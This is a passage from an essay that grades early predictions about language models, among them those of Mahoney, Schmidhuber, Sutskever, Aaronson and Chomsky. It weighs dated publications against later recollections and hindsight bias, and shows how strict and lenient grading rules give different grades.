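Mahoney's case is easier to check than Minsky's because his old web page survives. In the July 2009 version, he argued that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, but wrote "That is not known" about whether his benchmark would lead to AI. In a 2023 mailing-list message, he recalled starting the benchmark in 2006 with the claim that "all you need to pass the Turing test is text prediction".

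This is a fair summary of half the page. It drops the condition that the compression must be ideal, to which Mahoney had added "if it were possible", and it omits his doubt about the benchmark. The 2023 message was also more confident about whether a machine could learn language from unlabelled text alone:

| Question | Mahoney in 2009 | Grade | Mahoney in 2023 | Grade if it counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
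| Is text prediction enough to pass the Turing test? | Yes, if it is ideal | *Never claimed* for real machines | Yes | *Partly borne out* |
| Can a machine learn language from unlabelled text alone? | An open question | *Never claimed* | Yes, completely | *Borne out* |

Mahoney gave both 2023 answers after ChatGPT's release, so neither counts as foresight. Even if the one about the Turing test did, it would be only partly correct, because the systems that passed the test did not rely on prediction alone.

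Both of Mahoney's answers moved closer to what had happened. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had found this pattern in people who, before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, estimated the chances of various events. Up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had occurred. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found a similar shift in memory, even though participants rated the outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them. Mahoney may have been brief because he was writing to people interested in AI, not giving a history of his views. Either way, anyone who read only the 2023 message would give him too much credit.

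### Publication, testimony and hearsay

Schmidhuber's claims to credit rest mostly on dated publications. In the latest version of Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, he calls his 1991 work on pre-training "the P in ChatGPT", where the P stands for "pre-trained". He was already claiming to have been first with pre-training in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), which describes a stack of networks that he had pre-trained without labels to speed up later learning. But he also noted there that his LSTM networks could eventually do similar things without such pre-training, so he was not presenting it as the way forward.

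His claim to "the T in ChatGPT", which stands for "transformer", needs more interpretation. In *Munich 1991*, Schmidhuber (2026) describes a network he published in March 1991 as the first kind of transformer. In *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter article written with some help from AI, akmaier (2026) accepts that the network does the same calculation as a simplified form of attention, as Schmidhuber and two colleagues showed in 2021. But akmaier replies that the 2017 transformer combined this kind of mechanism with other components and a training method that worked on real text, and would credit inventors and popularisers each for what they did. That seems fair, but designing part of a successful machine is different from forecasting what the machine will do. The 1991 network is therefore graded *never claimed* on whether a transformer trained on text would become generally capable.

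akmaier also quotes Schmidhuber as writing in 2026 that in 1991 it was "already totally obvious" that networks like language models would not be enough for general intelligence. This is testimony 35 years after the event. His 1990 design did have senses and could act, so he evidently wanted more than text. To earn a grade, he would need a text from the time that considers a pure text predictor and says why it would fall short.

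Sutskever's testimony has better support. In March 2023 he told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that OpenAI had believed in its early days that compressing data well would let a machine learn without labels. People's memories of their own successes can be unreliable, but his account is credible because he had already pursued the same idea in his papers of 2011 and 2017. His recollection adds little to the credit he earns for those papers.

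Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and now runs Anthropic, has described an internal memo he wrote that year called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He says he argued in it that computing power and data matter more than clever methods. The memo itself could be good evidence because its wording is fixed, but his summary leaves out details needed to grade it, such as whether the memo singled out text and what would have proved it wrong. For now, his account counts as later testimony and gets no grade.

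The evidence about Phil Blunsom, who taught at Oxford and worked at DeepMind, is hearsay. In an online discussion of Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models* (2025), one commenter recalled that Blunsom often told people at Oxford that solving next-word prediction was "a viable meta path to AGI", and that almost nobody agreed. The commenter also recalled him saying early on that scale and better data were the key. If someone could date these remarks, they would be among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Blunsom's public slides from a 2017 Oxford course present translation, question answering and dialogue as forms of language modelling, which supports part of the commenter's account but is closer to Goodman's 2001 suggestion than to a claim about general intelligence.

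Claims that nobody foresaw modern language models are no more reliable. Another participant in the discussion wrote that no one in the field had expected them, then withdrew the remark when others objected.

### How sceptics remember their forecasts

Sceptics can look more prescient than they were when they change their objection. In 2015 Chomsky and his colleagues expected statistical methods to learn too little grammar, but in his 2023 article he objected that language models could learn too much. He had long held that predicting language doesn't explain it, so he didn't invent the new objection to escape the failed forecast. But someone who reads only the 2023 article would not learn that he had helped make that forecast.

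The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took the opposite approach in 2023, when critics revived a podcast he had recorded with Yudkowsky in 2009. He had said in the podcast that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI*, he wrote that he had been wrong not to take seriously the chance of dramatic change within the next decade. He had thought he was being as uncertain as possible, but he had demanded proof only from people who expected dramatic change, not from those who expected things to stay the same.

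He also offered the defence that even in hindsight he knew of no principle that would have let him predict what happened. This is a little too generous to everyone who missed it, since Hinton and Sutskever had published an argument by 2011. But it included no date or amount of text, so a careful reader could have accepted it and still expected to wait many decades.

Aaronson added that in 2014 he had been struck by the idea of training a chatbot on all the text on the internet, and had assumed that experts had a good reason for not trying it. He seems trustworthy because he had just admitted a large mistake, but he offers no record of the idea from 2014, so it gets no grade.

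Admissions of failure are generally easier to believe than claims of success, because people have less reason to make them up. In the comments on Aaronson's post, Ernest Davis, who helped create the Winograd schema test, wrote that in 2010, 2016 and even 2019 he had not foreseen the boom. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, wrote that the theory of 2010 had suggested no method should be able to achieve such progress in the foreseeable future.

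### One slogan under two rules

Mahoney's 2009 page has a section titled "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence", which people often shorten to "compression is intelligence". How much credit the claim deserves depends on how strictly a reader interprets it.

The slogan that compression and general intelligence are equivalent can get the lowest or the highest grade on the same evidence, depending on the grading rule. A strict rule uses the literal meaning, which implies that any machine that compresses text better than people do must be at least as intelligent as they are. GPT-Neo-125M predicts text better than people do but is far less intelligent, so the slogan is *not borne out*. A lenient rule gives credit if any reasonable interpretation came true. One such interpretation is that models that compress better tend to be more capable, and Huang and colleagues found that they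 do, so the slogan is *borne out*.

Mahoney's grade should be *never claimed*, because the text under the heading describes Hutter's theorem about an ideal agent that no computer can run and contains no forecast about real machines. People who merely repeated the slogan deserve no credit for it.

Other grades depend less on which rule is used. Hinton expected that networks would eventually understand the text on the web. Under the lenient rule, his prediction is *borne out* because the networks gained a wide range of abilities. A strict reader would insist on understanding, which people still dispute, and lower the grade to *partly borne out*. The lenient rule must also apply to sceptics. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work out which kind of pen the box was in. This is *not borne out* under the strict rule, but a lenient reader could grade it *borne out* by taking him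 to mean only the kinds of program that people could imagine in 1960. The timetable that Shen and colleagues gave for human performance fails under either rule, at least if human performance means guessing the next token as well as people do.
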